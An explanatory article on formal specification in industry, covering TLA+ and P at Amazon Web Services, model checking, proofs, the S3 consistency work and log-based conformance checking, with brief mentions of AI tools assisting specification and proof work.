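# Who Writes Formal Specifications at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Similar Firms

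## What a formal specification is and who can write one

A formal specification is a precise statement, in a language with a mathematical meaning, of what a computer system must do. Engineers usually describe a design in prose, diagrams and pseudo-code, which careful readers may interpret differently. A formal specification has exactly one meaning, so a program can check a design, or the finished code, against it. The field that develops these languages and their tools is called formal methods and is about fifty years old. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues recalled in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014) that industry long thought formal methods worth the effort only for things like avionics and medical devices. Since 2011, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, have applied them to large commercial systems. Microsoft, the database company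 MongoDB and others have published accounts of similar work.

Those accounts matter more now that AI models write machine-checked proofs as well as code. A proof establishes that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is the right one. Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, pointed out in *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* (Communications of the ACM, 2015) that a specification with a proof behind it "could be wrong if the requirements are incorrect". Galois, a contractor that verifies software for clients, forecasts in *Specifications Don't Exist* that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify programs that already have clean specifications, such as compilers, and then get stuck, because even Claude "can't tell us what to want".

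### Model, properties and environment

A full specification has three parts. The model is a simplified, precise description of the system's states and the steps between them. It is much shorter than the program; Newcombe and colleagues wanted to capture the essence of a design in a few hundred lines. A property is a statement, such as "no committed data is lost", that must hold for every behaviour of a model or program. A behaviour is one possible sequence of states. An environment assumption is something the author takes for granted about hardware, networks, compilers or callers, such as that a process keeps its local data until it restarts.

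Writers use the word "specification" differently. *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist* (Wayne, 2026) uses the term only for the model and treats the environment and the properties as separate. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses it for the properties and the assumptions together. The broad sense, in which a specification can be a model, properties or both, is the practical one for comparing companies.

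Wing (1990), in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods*, warns that people who specify large systems too often forget to write down their assumptions about the environment. She expresses the role of these assumptions as an implication, Environment ⇒ System. If the environment behaves as assumed, the system must behave as specified; otherwise, the system may do anything. Fonseca and colleagues found an unmet assumption in Chapar, a data store with machine-checked proofs. Its algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that may drop or repeat packets. A repeated packet could overwrite newer data with older data, even though the proof was valid.

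### A counter that loses an update

Suppose two processes, A and B, share a counter x that starts at 0. Each should add one to it, by reading x into a private copy and then writing back the copy plus one. When both have finished, x should be 2. A specification needs only a few lines:

```
start:     x = 0, pos[A] = pos[B] = "read"
Read(p):   if pos[p] = "read"   then copy[p] := x,      pos[p] := "write"
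Write(p):  if pos[p] = "write"  then x := copy[p] + 1,  pos[p] := "done"
property:  if pos[A] = pos[B] = "done" then x = 2
```

The assumptions are that each read and each write happens all at once, that nothing else touches x, and that neither process crashes.

A tool can now begin at the starting state, try every step that is possible there, and repeat this from each new state until no new ones turn up. The four steps can occur in six orders, because each process must read before it writes, and those orders pass through thirteen distinct states. In two of the orders one process finishes before the other begins, and x ends at 2. In the other four x ends at 1. The tool prints one of these as a counterexample, which is the input or sequence of steps by which a tool shows that a property fails:

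| Step | Action | A's copy | B's copy | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | A reads | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | B reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A writes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | B writes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tool found the bad order of steps, but everything else came from a person. A person decided to model adding one as two steps. If the model had used a single step, x would always end at 2 and the tool would find nothing wrong, whatever the real code did. A person also chose the property to check. The property "x never exceeds 2" sounds sensible for this counter, but it holds in all thirteen states, so checking it would not reveal the error. The designer must also decide how to respond, because the counterexample does not include a repair. The designer might add a lock, use a hardware instruction that adds in one step, or decide that a lost count does no harm because x only tallies page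 views.

### Safety and liveness

The counter's property, "if both processes have finished, x = 2", is a safety property, which Wayne describes in *Safety and Liveness Properties* as "bad things don't happen". A liveness property requires that good things eventually happen, for example that every request gets a response. An author usually needs both. The counter's safety property holds even if neither process ever moves, and it takes a liveness property, "both processes eventually finish", to rule that out. If the designer adds a lock and allows for crashes, process A may crash while holding the lock, leaving B to wait forever. The safety property still holds, because x is 2 whenever both processes finish, but the liveness property fails. Newcombe and colleagues report that modeling one data structure at AWS did not reveal a liveness bug because nobody had checked liveness.

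Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness exact in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every execution outside P begins with a finite sequence of states that cannot be extended to an execution in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to an execution in P. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

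If a system violates a safety property, some finite sequence of steps is always enough to show it, as four steps were for the counter. No finite sequence can refute a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. Model checkers therefore look for what Wayne calls a lasso, a path into a loop that the system could repeat for ever without the good thing happening.

### What tools do with a specification

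Model checking automatically explores a model's reachable states in search of a violation. It takes little skill beyond writing the model, but the number of possibilities grows fast. Ten processes like those in the counter example, each taking two steps, could run in about 2.4 quadrillion orders. Tools merge orders that reach the same state, but Lamport notes that exhaustive checking is still usually feasible only for small instances, though it catches a surprising number of errors there. Larger instances and the code itself go unchecked. Lim, writing in 2026 for Antithesis, a company that sells automated testing, reported bugs in every implementation of Raft the company had tested. Raft is a protocol by which several servers agree on one sequence of commands, and it has a TLA+ specification and a machine-checked proof. The specification assumes that each message is handled in one indivisible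 step, which rules out the fault in the counter example. But the software company HashiCorp's implementation handled some messages on a separate thread, so two steps could overlap, and servers that should have held identical data diverged.

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle/HOL or HOL Light, that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A proof can cover systems of every size at once. If each of n processes adds one to x in a single step, then x always equals the number of processes that have finished. This is true at the start and stays true after every step, so x = n at the end. Somebody has to find that intermediate statement, which is why proofs take more work than model checking. A proof doesn't check the properties themselves, the assumptions or whatever surrounds the verified part. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the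 protocols of three verified distributed systems and found none. They found 16 bugs elsewhere: 11 in the unverified code that joined the verified part to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. In one system, IronFleet, they changed seven lines to switch off the removal of duplicate requests, and the proof still went through. The developers replied that they had never meant the guarantee to include removing duplicates.

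A newer example is the compression library lean-zip, which comes with a Lean proof that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for any input under one gigabyte. In a test described on the blog kirancodes.me in April 2026, an AI agent ran the library on 105 million generated inputs and found no memory flaw in the verified code. It did find an overflow in Lean's own runtime and a way to make the library fail, but the proofs covered neither, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The theorem alone also doesn't show that the library makes data smaller, since it would hold equally for a program that copied its input unchanged.

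A contract specifies what must be true before a function is called and what will be true after the call. A tool tries to prove, one function at a time, that whenever the first condition holds, the function's code makes the second hold. For the counter, the condition before the call might be that x is below the largest number the machine can store, and the condition after it that x has grown by one. A's code and B's code each meet this contract when run alone, but together they lose an update. A simple contract does not rule out such interference, nor does it stop unverified callers from ignoring the condition before the call. It may not even guarantee that the function returns. A contract also covers only what somebody thought to put in it. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function named `inc` that subtracts one and is still "provably correct".

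The fourth use is testing. Engineers test production code against a reference model, a short executable program that gives the correct answers. In differential random testing, they run both on many random inputs and report every disagreement. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, describe a similar method for a database that spreads its data over many machines. Engineers generated random data and queries and compared the results with those of the ordinary version. Wayne describes the trade-off between model checking and testing as breadth against fidelity. Model checking covers all behaviours of an abstraction, while testing covers a sample of the real system's behaviours. Differential testing misses errors on inputs the generator never produced, and any mistake that the reference model and the code share. It is one kind of conformance checking, which is any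 method of testing whether running code behaves as its model allows. Another kind compares the logs of a running service with the model.

### Who can write one

Most people who deal with a specification only read it. Wing lists customers, implementers, users of the system and verifiers among the readers, and notes that one person may play several roles. It is harder to say who can write one, because writing takes two kinds of knowledge that one person seldom has: how to express things in the language, and what the system is for. Even after decades of practice, Lamport could not help an engineer write a specification before he understood her problem.

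The system's designer knows what the system is meant to do but must learn how to specify it formally. Another service engineer, meaning a programmer who builds and runs the product and has no background in formal methods, must learn this too. This engineer may also have to learn a colleague's design, and may notice things in it that the colleague did not. A verification specialist, hired or trained mainly to write specifications and proofs, knows the formal methods but must learn what the system is meant to do from the people who built it.

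An outside academic or contractor is even further removed from the system, but can still specify it successfully. Pamela Zave modelled Chord, a protocol that a group at MIT had designed, and found serious bugs in it. Her paper helped to persuade Newcombe that formal methods suited real systems. The Galois article shows the usual difficulty, which is that clients tend to say they have never thought about a situation when asked whether the specification should permit some behaviour in it.

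Sometimes a standards body has already decided what the system should do, and the author transcribes its text. This works well when the text is exact. RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, has a formal version in a language called Sail, and a tool translated that version into Lean for a proof that the Ethereum Foundation discussed in 2026. The approach worked badly for PDF, on which Galois spent several years with the association that maintains the standard. Programs that open PDF files accept many files that break the rules, and each program repairs them in its own way. The finished specification matched neither those programs nor any agreed idea of correct behaviour.

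The last candidate is an AI model. Brooker and Desai expected AI assistants to soon help developers create specifications. Liang's *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, worked on lean-zip with the coding agent Claude Code through about 660 sessions in two months. When a person and an AI model work together like this, whoever chose the theorems has to count as the specification's writer, because a proof assistant can check everything after that choice.

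Five questions make the industrial cases comparable:

1. Who wrote the specification? Where several people shared the work, the one who chose the properties matters most.
2. How long did learning and writing take? A person learns a language once but writes a new specification for each system, so a single combined figure can mislead.
3. How large is it? Someone has to read it to judge whether it is right, and a few hundred lines are a different proposition from tens of thousands.
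4. What defects did it find? A flaw in a design, an error in code and an ambiguity in a document are different finds, and ordinary testing might have caught some of them anyway.
5. How is it tied to the code? There may be no tie at all, or there may be tests, log checks or a proof. The tightest ties are extraction, in which a tool generates the program from the specification, and refinement, in which someone proves that separately written code matches it. Specifications fit for either are much harder to write, *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* explains, because the author gives up a level of abstraction.

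## Amazon's service engineers and TLA+, 2011 to 2014

Chris Newcombe designed and reviewed distributed systems at Amazon, in which many machines cooperate over a network. People regarded the systems as successes, but Newcombe was dissatisfied because bugs and operational problems kept turning up. The code already contained assertions, which check the programmer's expectations while a program runs, and the systems could recover from many faults. But recovery can't help once a bug has permanently damaged a customer's data, so he looked for ways to prevent such bugs. At first he did not consider formal methods, because of their reputation in industry. He and five other Amazon engineers tell this story in their 2014 report and in the version that Communications of the ACM published in April 2015, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. The six were not specialists in formal methods. Marc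 Brooker, one of them, contrasts himself with the "actual formal methods experts" who joined AWS later, in a post titled *Getting into formal specification, and getting my team into it too*.

### From Chord to TLA+

Pamela Zave's study of Chord changed Newcombe's mind. Chord lets many machines share data storage without a central index. Each machine has a number and keeps a pointer to its successor, the machine with the next higher number, so that the machines form a ring. Each also keeps a pointer to a second successor in case the first fails. Chord's designers had advertised its "provable correctness", and their paper won a test-of-time award in 2011. In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord*, Zave found that no published version of the protocol was correct, even under the designers' own assumptions about failures. She used Alloy, a specification language whose tool checks every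 case up to a small size.

One of her counterexamples starts with a ring of two machines, 25 and 60. Each has the other as its successor and itself as its second successor. Machines 31 and 19 join, one in each gap, and the old machines now point to the newcomers but have not yet updated their second successors. If both newcomers then fail, each old machine falls back on its second successor, which is itself. The network has split into two rings of one machine each, and the protocol can never rejoin them. The computer scientist David Wetherall, who reviewed the paper, thought it unclear how much such flaws matter in practice, since running systems may have other ways to repair a broken ring. For Newcombe, it was enough that a small model had exposed serious mistakes in a strong group's work.

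He then tried Alloy on a concurrent algorithm he had chosen. He liked how it described a system as sequences of states, but Newcombe and colleagues found no practical way to represent some of the data in other AWS designs, such as variable-length lists of nested records. He came across TLA+ in the appendix of a paper on Paxos, a protocol by which machines agree on a value despite failures. Lamport had designed both the protocol and the language, which gave Newcombe some confidence. Engineers at the computer makers DEC and Compaq had also used TLA+ on the intricate protocols that keep processors' caches consistent. Those protocols ignored failures, so he looked for and found papers that modelled them. He then specified his test algorithm again in TLA+. Both languages could handle it, but TLA+ was much more expressive. The engineers stopped searching there because they wanted a tool that met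 their needs and weren't trying to survey the field, so their choice is weak evidence against the other languages.

### What a programmer sees

A TLA+ specification describes a system by its variables and its actions. An action is a logical formula that relates the values of the variables before a step to their values after it, and a prime marks the later value. For the counter in the previous section, the step in which process p reads x could look like this:

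```
Read(p) == /\ pc[p] = "read"
           /\ copy' = [copy EXCEPT ![p] = x]
           /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![p] = "write"]
           /\ x' = x
```

The sign `/\` means "and", and `pc` records which step each process has reached. The first line is the condition for taking the step. The second requires that p's private copy equal x afterwards and that the other copies stay the same. The third moves p to its next step. The last line requires x to keep its value. No programmer would think to write that, but without it the formula would allow x to take any value.

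PlusCal, the companion language, hides most of this. It resembles a program in the style of C, and a tool translates it into TLA+ with one key press:

```
process (P \in {"A", "B"})
variable copy = 0;
{
  read:  copy := x;
  write: x := copy + 1;
}
```

Everything between one label and the next happens in a single indivisible step. Deleting the label `write:` would merge the two steps, and the model would no longer include the lost update. Several Amazon engineers found they were more productive in PlusCal, while others needed the flexibility of plain TLA+. PlusCal users still have to know some TLA+, because PlusCal's expressions are TLA+ and the TLA+ translation shows exactly what a piece of PlusCal means. The model checker, TLC, also works on the translation. One small difficulty that surprised Brooker at first was that the printed documentation uses mathematical symbols such as ∃, while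 users have to type a code for each.

In both languages the author can see the state of the whole system at once. A TLA+ property can compare the data on all the servers in one line, even though a real server cannot read another server's memory. Murat Demirbas, who later taught TLA+ inside AWS, explains in *Beyond the Code* (2023) that this simplification keeps models short. Engineers in his seminar objected that a model of a commit protocol used shared memory when the real machines exchange messages. He wrote a second version with messages, which was longer and showed no interesting new behaviour.

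Newcombe and his co-authors printed no specifications, because the unfamiliar syntax can put newcomers off. But Brooker published a small one in *Exploring TLA+ with two-phase commit* (2013). In two-phase commit, a coordinator asks every participant whether it can make a change and orders the change only if all agree. The protocol fits on one page, but TLC found 296 distinct states with three participants and 5,480 with five.

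### DynamoDB

Newcombe tried to persuade his colleagues to adopt TLA+, but they had almost no spare time for it until a need arose. In January 2012 Amazon launched DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres and promises strong consistency, which means roughly that a read returns the latest write. Tim Rath had built the parts that copy the data and handle failures. He tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and the system ran for long periods under heavy load on real hardware. He also wrote detailed informal proofs of the design, which exposed several bugs in early versions.

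Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. He ran TLC on ten machines in Amazon's own cloud, each with eight cores and 23 GB of memory. He first checked a small, complicated part of the algorithm and found nothing wrong. When he checked the broader fault-tolerant algorithm, TLC found that the database could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recoveries interleaved with other work. The shortest trace showing the bug had 35 steps. Even with only two possible events at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of that length, so a test could easily miss the bad one. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug, and Rath was convinced that more reviews and testing would not have found it. TLC later found two more serious bugs in other algorithms.

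Rath added in a comment on *Challenges in Designing at Scale*, a post by the AWS engineer James Hamilton, that the traces made the bugs easy to understand and that the bugs were easy to fix. He wrote that such a bug could stay hidden for years in a smaller service, but that as a system grows, an event that would have taken years to occur can happen within months or days.

Rath believed that the TLA+ work was more reliable than his informal proofs and took less time. But he had already written the proofs, so he knew the design unusually well when he began to specify it. His work after the launch is better evidence of the benefit. He designed a feature for moving data between data centres and quickly added it to the existing specification, and TLC found a subtle bug in the first design.

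DynamoDB's engineers kept using the specification. In a 2022 paper, which Markus Kuppe quotes in the mailing-list discussion *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, they wrote that they add each new feature affecting the replication protocol to the specification and check it again. The outage in the discussion's title began in October 2025 in a different part of the service, the automation that maintains DynamoDB's network addresses. Demirbas modelled that fault in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025). A slow process overwrote a new address plan with an old one, and a faster process then deleted the old plan as out of date while it was in use. Demirbas had asked ChatGPT to translate someone else's model into TLA+. The translation treated each process's work as one indivisible step, so the model could not show the fault until Demirbas split the work into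 three steps.

### S3, EBS and the lock manager

After the DynamoDB work, Newcombe and Rath presented TLA+ to Amazon's other engineers. A team working on S3, Amazon's file storage service, asked for help straight after the talk. It had a new fault-tolerant network algorithm, documented in many large and complicated diagrams, and had been thinking of writing a Java program to try every possible execution. Instead, Fan Zhang wrote two versions of a specification over a couple of weeks. She used TLC to find two subtle bugs and confirm the repairs. She then tried new features and optimizations on the model, and TLC quickly showed that some would have introduced bugs.

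Bogdan Munteanu first used TLA+ on a bug his team already knew about, which had slipped through several design and code reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. He spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. When he modeled the repair that the team had already designed and reviewed, TLC found that the problem could still occur through a different sequence of steps. The engineers then proposed a stronger repair, which passed. Munteanu's next specification, of another algorithm, revealed no bugs but exposed several important ambiguities in the documentation.

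Brooker worked on EBS, which provides disks to virtual machines over the network. Part of its software compared four records of each disk's state and tried to bring them into agreement. Brooker recalls that the code would work for months, and then a network failure would set off a lot of strange behaviour at once. The team spent a day drawing all the states and transitions on a whiteboard, which simplified the code and removed many bugs, but Brooker wanted to know whether the transitions always led to agreement. He tried two model checkers, Alloy and Spin, but did not become comfortable with Spin. The following year, while struggling to use Alloy on changes to how EBS copies data, he went to Newcombe and Rath's talk. He taught himself PlusCal and TLA+ and found three bugs with PlusCal.

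Michael Deardeuff also taught himself TLA+. He found a critical bug in one of AWS's most important new algorithms, then devised a fix and verified it. Newcombe independently specified the same algorithm in a quite different style and found the same bug. Newcombe and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefits don't depend much on who writes the specification. The result is encouraging, but it involves only one bug and two capable engineers, one of whom had brought TLA+ to Amazon.

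They list six components from four systems. The line counts leave out comments.

| System | Component | Lines | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Fault-tolerant low-level network algorithm | 804 | PlusCal | 2 bugs, and further bugs in proposed optimizations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 | PlusCal | 1 bug, and a bug in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 | TLA+ | 3 bugs, some with traces of 35 steps |
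| EBS | Volume management | 102 | PlusCal | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 | PlusCal | Improved confidence; missed a liveness bug because nobody checked liveness |
| Internal lock manager | Fault-tolerant replication and reconfiguration | 318 | TLA+ | 1 bug; verified an aggressive optimization |

That makes ten bugs from about 3,000 lines of specification, excluding those in proposed changes. The shortest specification revealed as many bugs as the longest. One of the ten was probably the bug that Munteanu's team already knew about, since the second row matches his story. The table covers only some of the ten systems on which Amazon's engineers had used TLA+ by then, and the paper gives no count of the bugs that ordinary testing found in the same components. The figures therefore show that short specifications can reveal serious design errors, but they can't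 be used to calculate a rate.

### The properties nobody wrote

A lock-free data structure lets several processes work on the same data without any of them waiting for a lock. Its purpose is to keep work moving, which is a liveness property. Specifying the lock manager's structure raised the engineers' confidence in the design, but the design still had a liveness bug, which TLC did not find because they had not asked it to check liveness. A liveness check needs both the property and a statement of which processes the system must keep running. Without that statement, TLC will report that a process might simply stop.

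Safety properties can be missing too, as Brooker showed with his two-phase commit example. He deliberately broke the protocol so that the coordinator ignored one participant's refusal, and TLC reported no error. His properties required every process to finish, every state to be one of the expected ones, and the participants either all to make the change or all to abandon it. The broken protocol satisfied these properties because every participant made the change, including the one that had refused. TLC caught the fault only after he added an assertion that no participant makes the change once any has refused. Brooker concluded that it is easy to write a specification with properties that hold, but much harder to find properties that cover every case that matters. He wished for a tool that would randomly change a specification and show which changes no property catches.

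### How TLA+ spread

Newcombe and Rath believed that engineers think about debugging rather than verification, so they called their talk "Debugging Designs" and described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". At first they avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", and they didn't explain that TLA stands for "temporal logic of actions", because the name makes the language seem more complicated than it is.

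After Zhang's success, managers recommended TLA+ to other teams working on S3, whose engineers specified two more critical algorithms and a new feature. Zhang, still quite new to the language, helped teach them to write their first specifications. By 2014 seven teams had used TLA+. Executives were encouraging teams to write specifications for new features and major design changes, and managers set aside engineering time for this in their annual plans.

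Engineers usually began with a prose design document and turned parts of it into PlusCal or TLA+. This often gave them useful insights before they had finished a specification or run TLC. For example, Newcombe specified a colleague's design for a replication system at two levels of detail, and came to understand it well enough to propose a change that greatly reduced the time it took to write data. Specifications could also serve as documentation. Brooker's *Fifteen Years of TLA+* (2024) quotes a 2020 paper in which he and colleagues judged this to be perhaps the most useful role TLA+ had played in a later project.

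The 2015 article lists among its key insights that Amazon's engineers "routinely" apply formal methods to complex software. AWS's later description is more modest. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), in *TLA+ at AWS*, counted more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code repository but called the use of the language "sporadic". Typically an engineer with a hard problem hears about TLA+, learns it alone, fixes the design and moves on. *Beyond the Code* describes the same pattern and adds that the engineer may not meet another suitable problem for a couple of years. Encouragement from managers had evidently not made specification a normal part of every project.

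### Two to three weeks

Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers "from entry level to Principal" learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks. Some did it on evenings and weekends, without help. Rath and Munteanu each learned the language and wrote a first specification in that time. The two to three weeks don't include time spent understanding the system, which Rath had designed himself. Munteanu later moved to Dropbox and guided an engineer there through a first specification. In an email that Lamport quotes in *Industrial Use of TLA+*, Munteanu says the engineer spent longer understanding the protocol than learning TLA+.

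However, most of the people in these accounts had chosen to learn TLA+, and nobody reports how many others tried it and gave up. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche, who put the learning time at under a week, noted "survival bias?" beside the claim that engineers could pick the language up quickly. Brooker found that TLA+ appealed most to people who already felt that testing was failing them. Some colleagues doubted that correct software was achievable, and others had not yet had enough trouble to want help. The accounts also come from enthusiasts. Newcombe, for example, has called TLA+ the most valuable thing he learned in his career. The two-to-three-week figure is good evidence about motivated engineers with a pressing problem, but not about how a whole department would fare. AWS engineers later reported that many colleagues struggled with the language.

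The syntax may also be easier to learn than abstraction, the choice of what to leave out. Demirbas saw two senior engineers become productive within a couple of days, one by specifying a subsystem of his model and the other by writing variants of it. Even so, after ten weeks of seminars he found abstraction the hardest thing to teach. Newcombe and his co-authors likewise say that making a model capture what matters about the real system is a difficult skill that takes thoughtful practice.

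### From the design to the code

Engineers who heard about TLA+ usually asked how anyone could know the code correctly implements the verified design. "The answer is we do not know," Newcombe and his co-authors write in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. They knew of no tool that could check code against a TLA+ specification, or generate the code from one, for systems as large and complex as theirs.

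They argue that specifications help anyway. Programmers who faithfully implement a broken design will almost certainly produce broken code, and they are unlikely to notice the design flaw while coding. Engineers who understand a design better are also more likely to implement it correctly. Finally, to explain why a design is safe, an engineer looks for an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step and rules out the bad outcomes. Programmers can then put local pieces of that invariant into the production code as assertions, which can catch some departures from the design while the service runs, though only in the executions that occur.

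Even when checking designs, the engineers could not use TLA+ to rule out one kind of failure. When a server pauses briefly, its clients can stop waiting and resend their requests. The extra requests slow the server further, and customers can find the service unusable even though every step follows the design. A TLA+ property could set a limit on response time, but it would be unrealistic because AWS's disks, networks and operating systems guarantee no such limit. The engineers knew of no practical way to model a real system so that a tool could predict this kind of collapse, and they used other techniques to reduce the risk.

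## Amazon S3: state machines in P and reference models in Rust

Brooker and Desai report that when TLA+ spread beyond its first teams at AWS, many engineers struggled to learn it and become productive with it, though they give no figures. They think the difficulty comes from the language's defining trait, which is that it looks more like mathematics than like the code most developers write. Desai co-wrote the 2013 paper on P, the language AWS adopted alongside TLA+, so he is not a neutral judge of the two.

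AWS had a second reason to look beyond TLA+. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche praised TLA+ for exploring designs quickly but rated it weak at checking that code conforms to the model and at preventing the code from drifting away from it. P offered a more familiar notation, and its developers later added a way to check running services. The engineers of one S3 component wrote their specification in Rust, the same language as the component's code.

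Programmers use P to describe a system as state machines that send one another messages. Most Amazon developers build microservices, small programs that cooperate over a network, so they already think in roughly these terms. Microsoft engineers first used P on the USB 3.0 drivers for Windows 8, according to P's *Case Studies*. AWS has developed P since 2019, and teams working on S3, EBS, DynamoDB, Aurora and other services have used it.

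### Two machines and a monitor

The tutorial P's *Client Server* models a bank that must leave at least 10 dollars in every account. A smaller version, with a single account that starts at 100 dollars, could look like this:

```
event eWithdraw: (client: Client, amount: int);
event eReply: (paid: int, balance: int);

machine Bank {
  var balance: int;
  start state Open {
    entry { balance = 100; }
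    on eWithdraw do (req: (client: Client, amount: int)) {
      if (balance - req.amount >= 10) {
        balance = balance - req.amount;
        send req.client, eReply, (paid = req.amount, balance = balance);
      } else {
        send req.client, eReply, (paid = 0, balance = balance);
      }
    }
  }
}

machine Client {
  start state Asking {
    entry (bank: Bank) {
      send bank, eWithdraw, (client = this, amount = 60);
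    }
    ignore eReply;
  }
}

spec BalanceIsRight observes eReply {
  var total: int;
  start state Watching {
    on eReply do (r: (paid: int, balance: int)) {
      total = total + r.paid;
      assert r.balance == 100 - total;
    }
  }
}
```

The two machines are the model. `send` puts a message in another machine's queue, and the receiving machine runs its code for that kind of message. The last block is a monitor, which states the property. It keeps its own total of everything the bank has paid out and fails if the bank reports a balance that disagrees with that total. According to P's documentation, a monitor cannot send messages, so it cannot influence the system, and P runs it as soon as a machine sends a message the monitor observes. To express a liveness property, the author marks one of the monitor's states as "hot", for example the state in which a request is still waiting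 for its answer. The checker reports any execution that fails to leave the hot state.

With two clients, the bank pays the first 60 dollars and refuses the second request. Suppose instead that the designer runs two bank servers that share a separate database, and each server reads the balance and then writes the new one. Both can read 100 before either writes. Each then pays 60 and stores and reports a balance of 40. At the second reply, the monitor's total is 120, the balance should be −20, and the assertion fails. This is the same lost update as with the shared counter, and a weaker property, such as every reported balance being at least 10, would again not have detected it.

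The author must also write test drivers, which set how many machines of each kind exist. In the tutorial, the checker runs each test on 1,000 schedules, or orderings of the machines' steps. A pass therefore covers only the schedules tried, with the number of clients in that test. According to P's documentation, the S3 team used P this way, on particular configurations. A newer part of P can prove a design correct for every configuration, but users must supply further assumptions about the system.

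### Making S3 consistent

Until December 2020, a customer who replaced an object in S3 and immediately read it back could occasionally get the old version. That did little harm when S3 mostly held website images and backups. But customers who ran data analysis on S3 needed to read the latest version, and some built workarounds. *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (All Things Distributed, 2021) describes how Netflix, for example, kept a record in DynamoDB to detect stale reads.

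The cause was the caches in front of S3's index, which holds each object's name, tags and other metadata. S3 stores several copies of each index entry. A write must reach a majority of the copies and a read must consult a majority, so every read should include at least one copy with the latest write. The caches broke this guarantee. Seth Markle, an S3 engineer, gave an example in a talk that Kazuya transcribed by machine in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. A customer reads value B through one cache server, which keeps it. Another request then writes C through a different cache server, and C reaches all the stored copies. If the next read goes through the first server, it returns B.

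Skipping the caches would have cured the problem at the price of speed. The team added two components instead, a journal and a witness:

1. Every write passes through the journal, a chain of servers that puts all writes in one order and gives each a sequence number.
2. A cache server stores the sequence number together with the value.
3. The witness holds the latest sequence numbers in memory, and nothing else.
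4. Before a cache server answers a read, it asks the witness whether a later write to the object has arrived. If so, it fetches the value from storage.

The witness may overestimate, since that only causes an unnecessary trip to storage, but underestimating would give customers stale data. The journal created a new problem, because one failed server in the chain would stop every write behind it. Its servers therefore monitor their neighbours, and a separate system reconfigures the chain within milliseconds of a failure. All of this had to stay correct while customers read, replaced and deleted the same object at once. According to All Things Distributed, an error that occurs once in a billion requests happens several times a day at S3's scale.

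The S3 team modelled all the core protocols in P. Desai worked on the project as a member of the team, according to the speaker's biography for his talk *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems*. He had spent more than two years on formal verification at Microsoft Research before finishing a doctorate at Berkeley in 2019. So at least one verification specialist took part, and it is unclear from the accounts how much of the modelling he did and how much the service engineers did. S3 is therefore a poor test of whether P lets ordinary programmers write specifications without a specialist's help.

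Brooker and Desai write that P helped the team eliminate "several design-level bugs" early, but they don't describe the bugs or say how many there were. The TLA+ engineers had been much more specific in 2014. P's developers report that in a smaller project, on the protocol AWS uses to update software on small connected devices, the team found three bugs in the model that pointed to possible faults in the real implementation.

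Checking the feature took more effort than implementing it. The work included P models, ordinary tests, deductive proofs of the caching algorithm and model checking of runnable code. This was far more effort than the two or three weeks in which an engineer could learn TLA+ and specify one algorithm, but it covered all of these techniques and a much larger change.

Formal specification also helped with an older fault in the S3 index, as Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, describes in AWS's *An unexpected discovery*. Engineers knew the fault existed because the system kept recovering from it, but for some time they could not find its cause. They found it by building a formal specification, then proved that no other bugs of the same type remained. Cook adds that the team had been releasing changes to the index three or four times a year and now felt able to do so every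 one to two months. He doesn't name the language or the people who wrote the specification, and other changes at S3 may have contributed to the faster pace.

Formal modelling also helped AWS engineers find a way to speed up commits in Aurora, Amazon's relational database. When a transaction changes data on several machines, the machines must agree on whether to commit it, and the customer waits while their messages cross the network. The engineers modelled the commit protocol in both P and TLA+ and saw that they could cut the wait from two network round trips (four messages in a row) to 1.5 (three messages) without giving up any safety property. Brooker and Desai say such results are typical for teams that adopt formal methods, partly because cautious engineers will try a bolder design if a tool can check it.

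### Replaying a service's logs

Service teams at AWS kept asking P's developers what engineers had already asked about TLA+, namely how to connect a checked design to the code. In 2023 the P team built PObserve, which checks the logs of a real service against the monitors that engineers wrote for the design. In the bank example, two servers might have written these lines:

```
10:00:00.120  server-1  reply  paid=60  balance=40
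10:00:00.125  server-2  reply  paid=60  balance=40
```

P's description of PObserve sets out the process:

1. The service writes structured logs as it runs, either in an integration test or in production.
2. A parser turns each relevant line into a P event with a timestamp. Here each line becomes an `eReply`. The team has to write this parser itself, in Java.
3. PObserve merges the events from all the servers into a single stream, sorted by time.
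4. It passes each monitor the events that the monitor observes.
5. The monitor processes them just as it did during model checking. `BalanceIsRight` accepts the first reply and fails on the second, and PObserve reports a violation.

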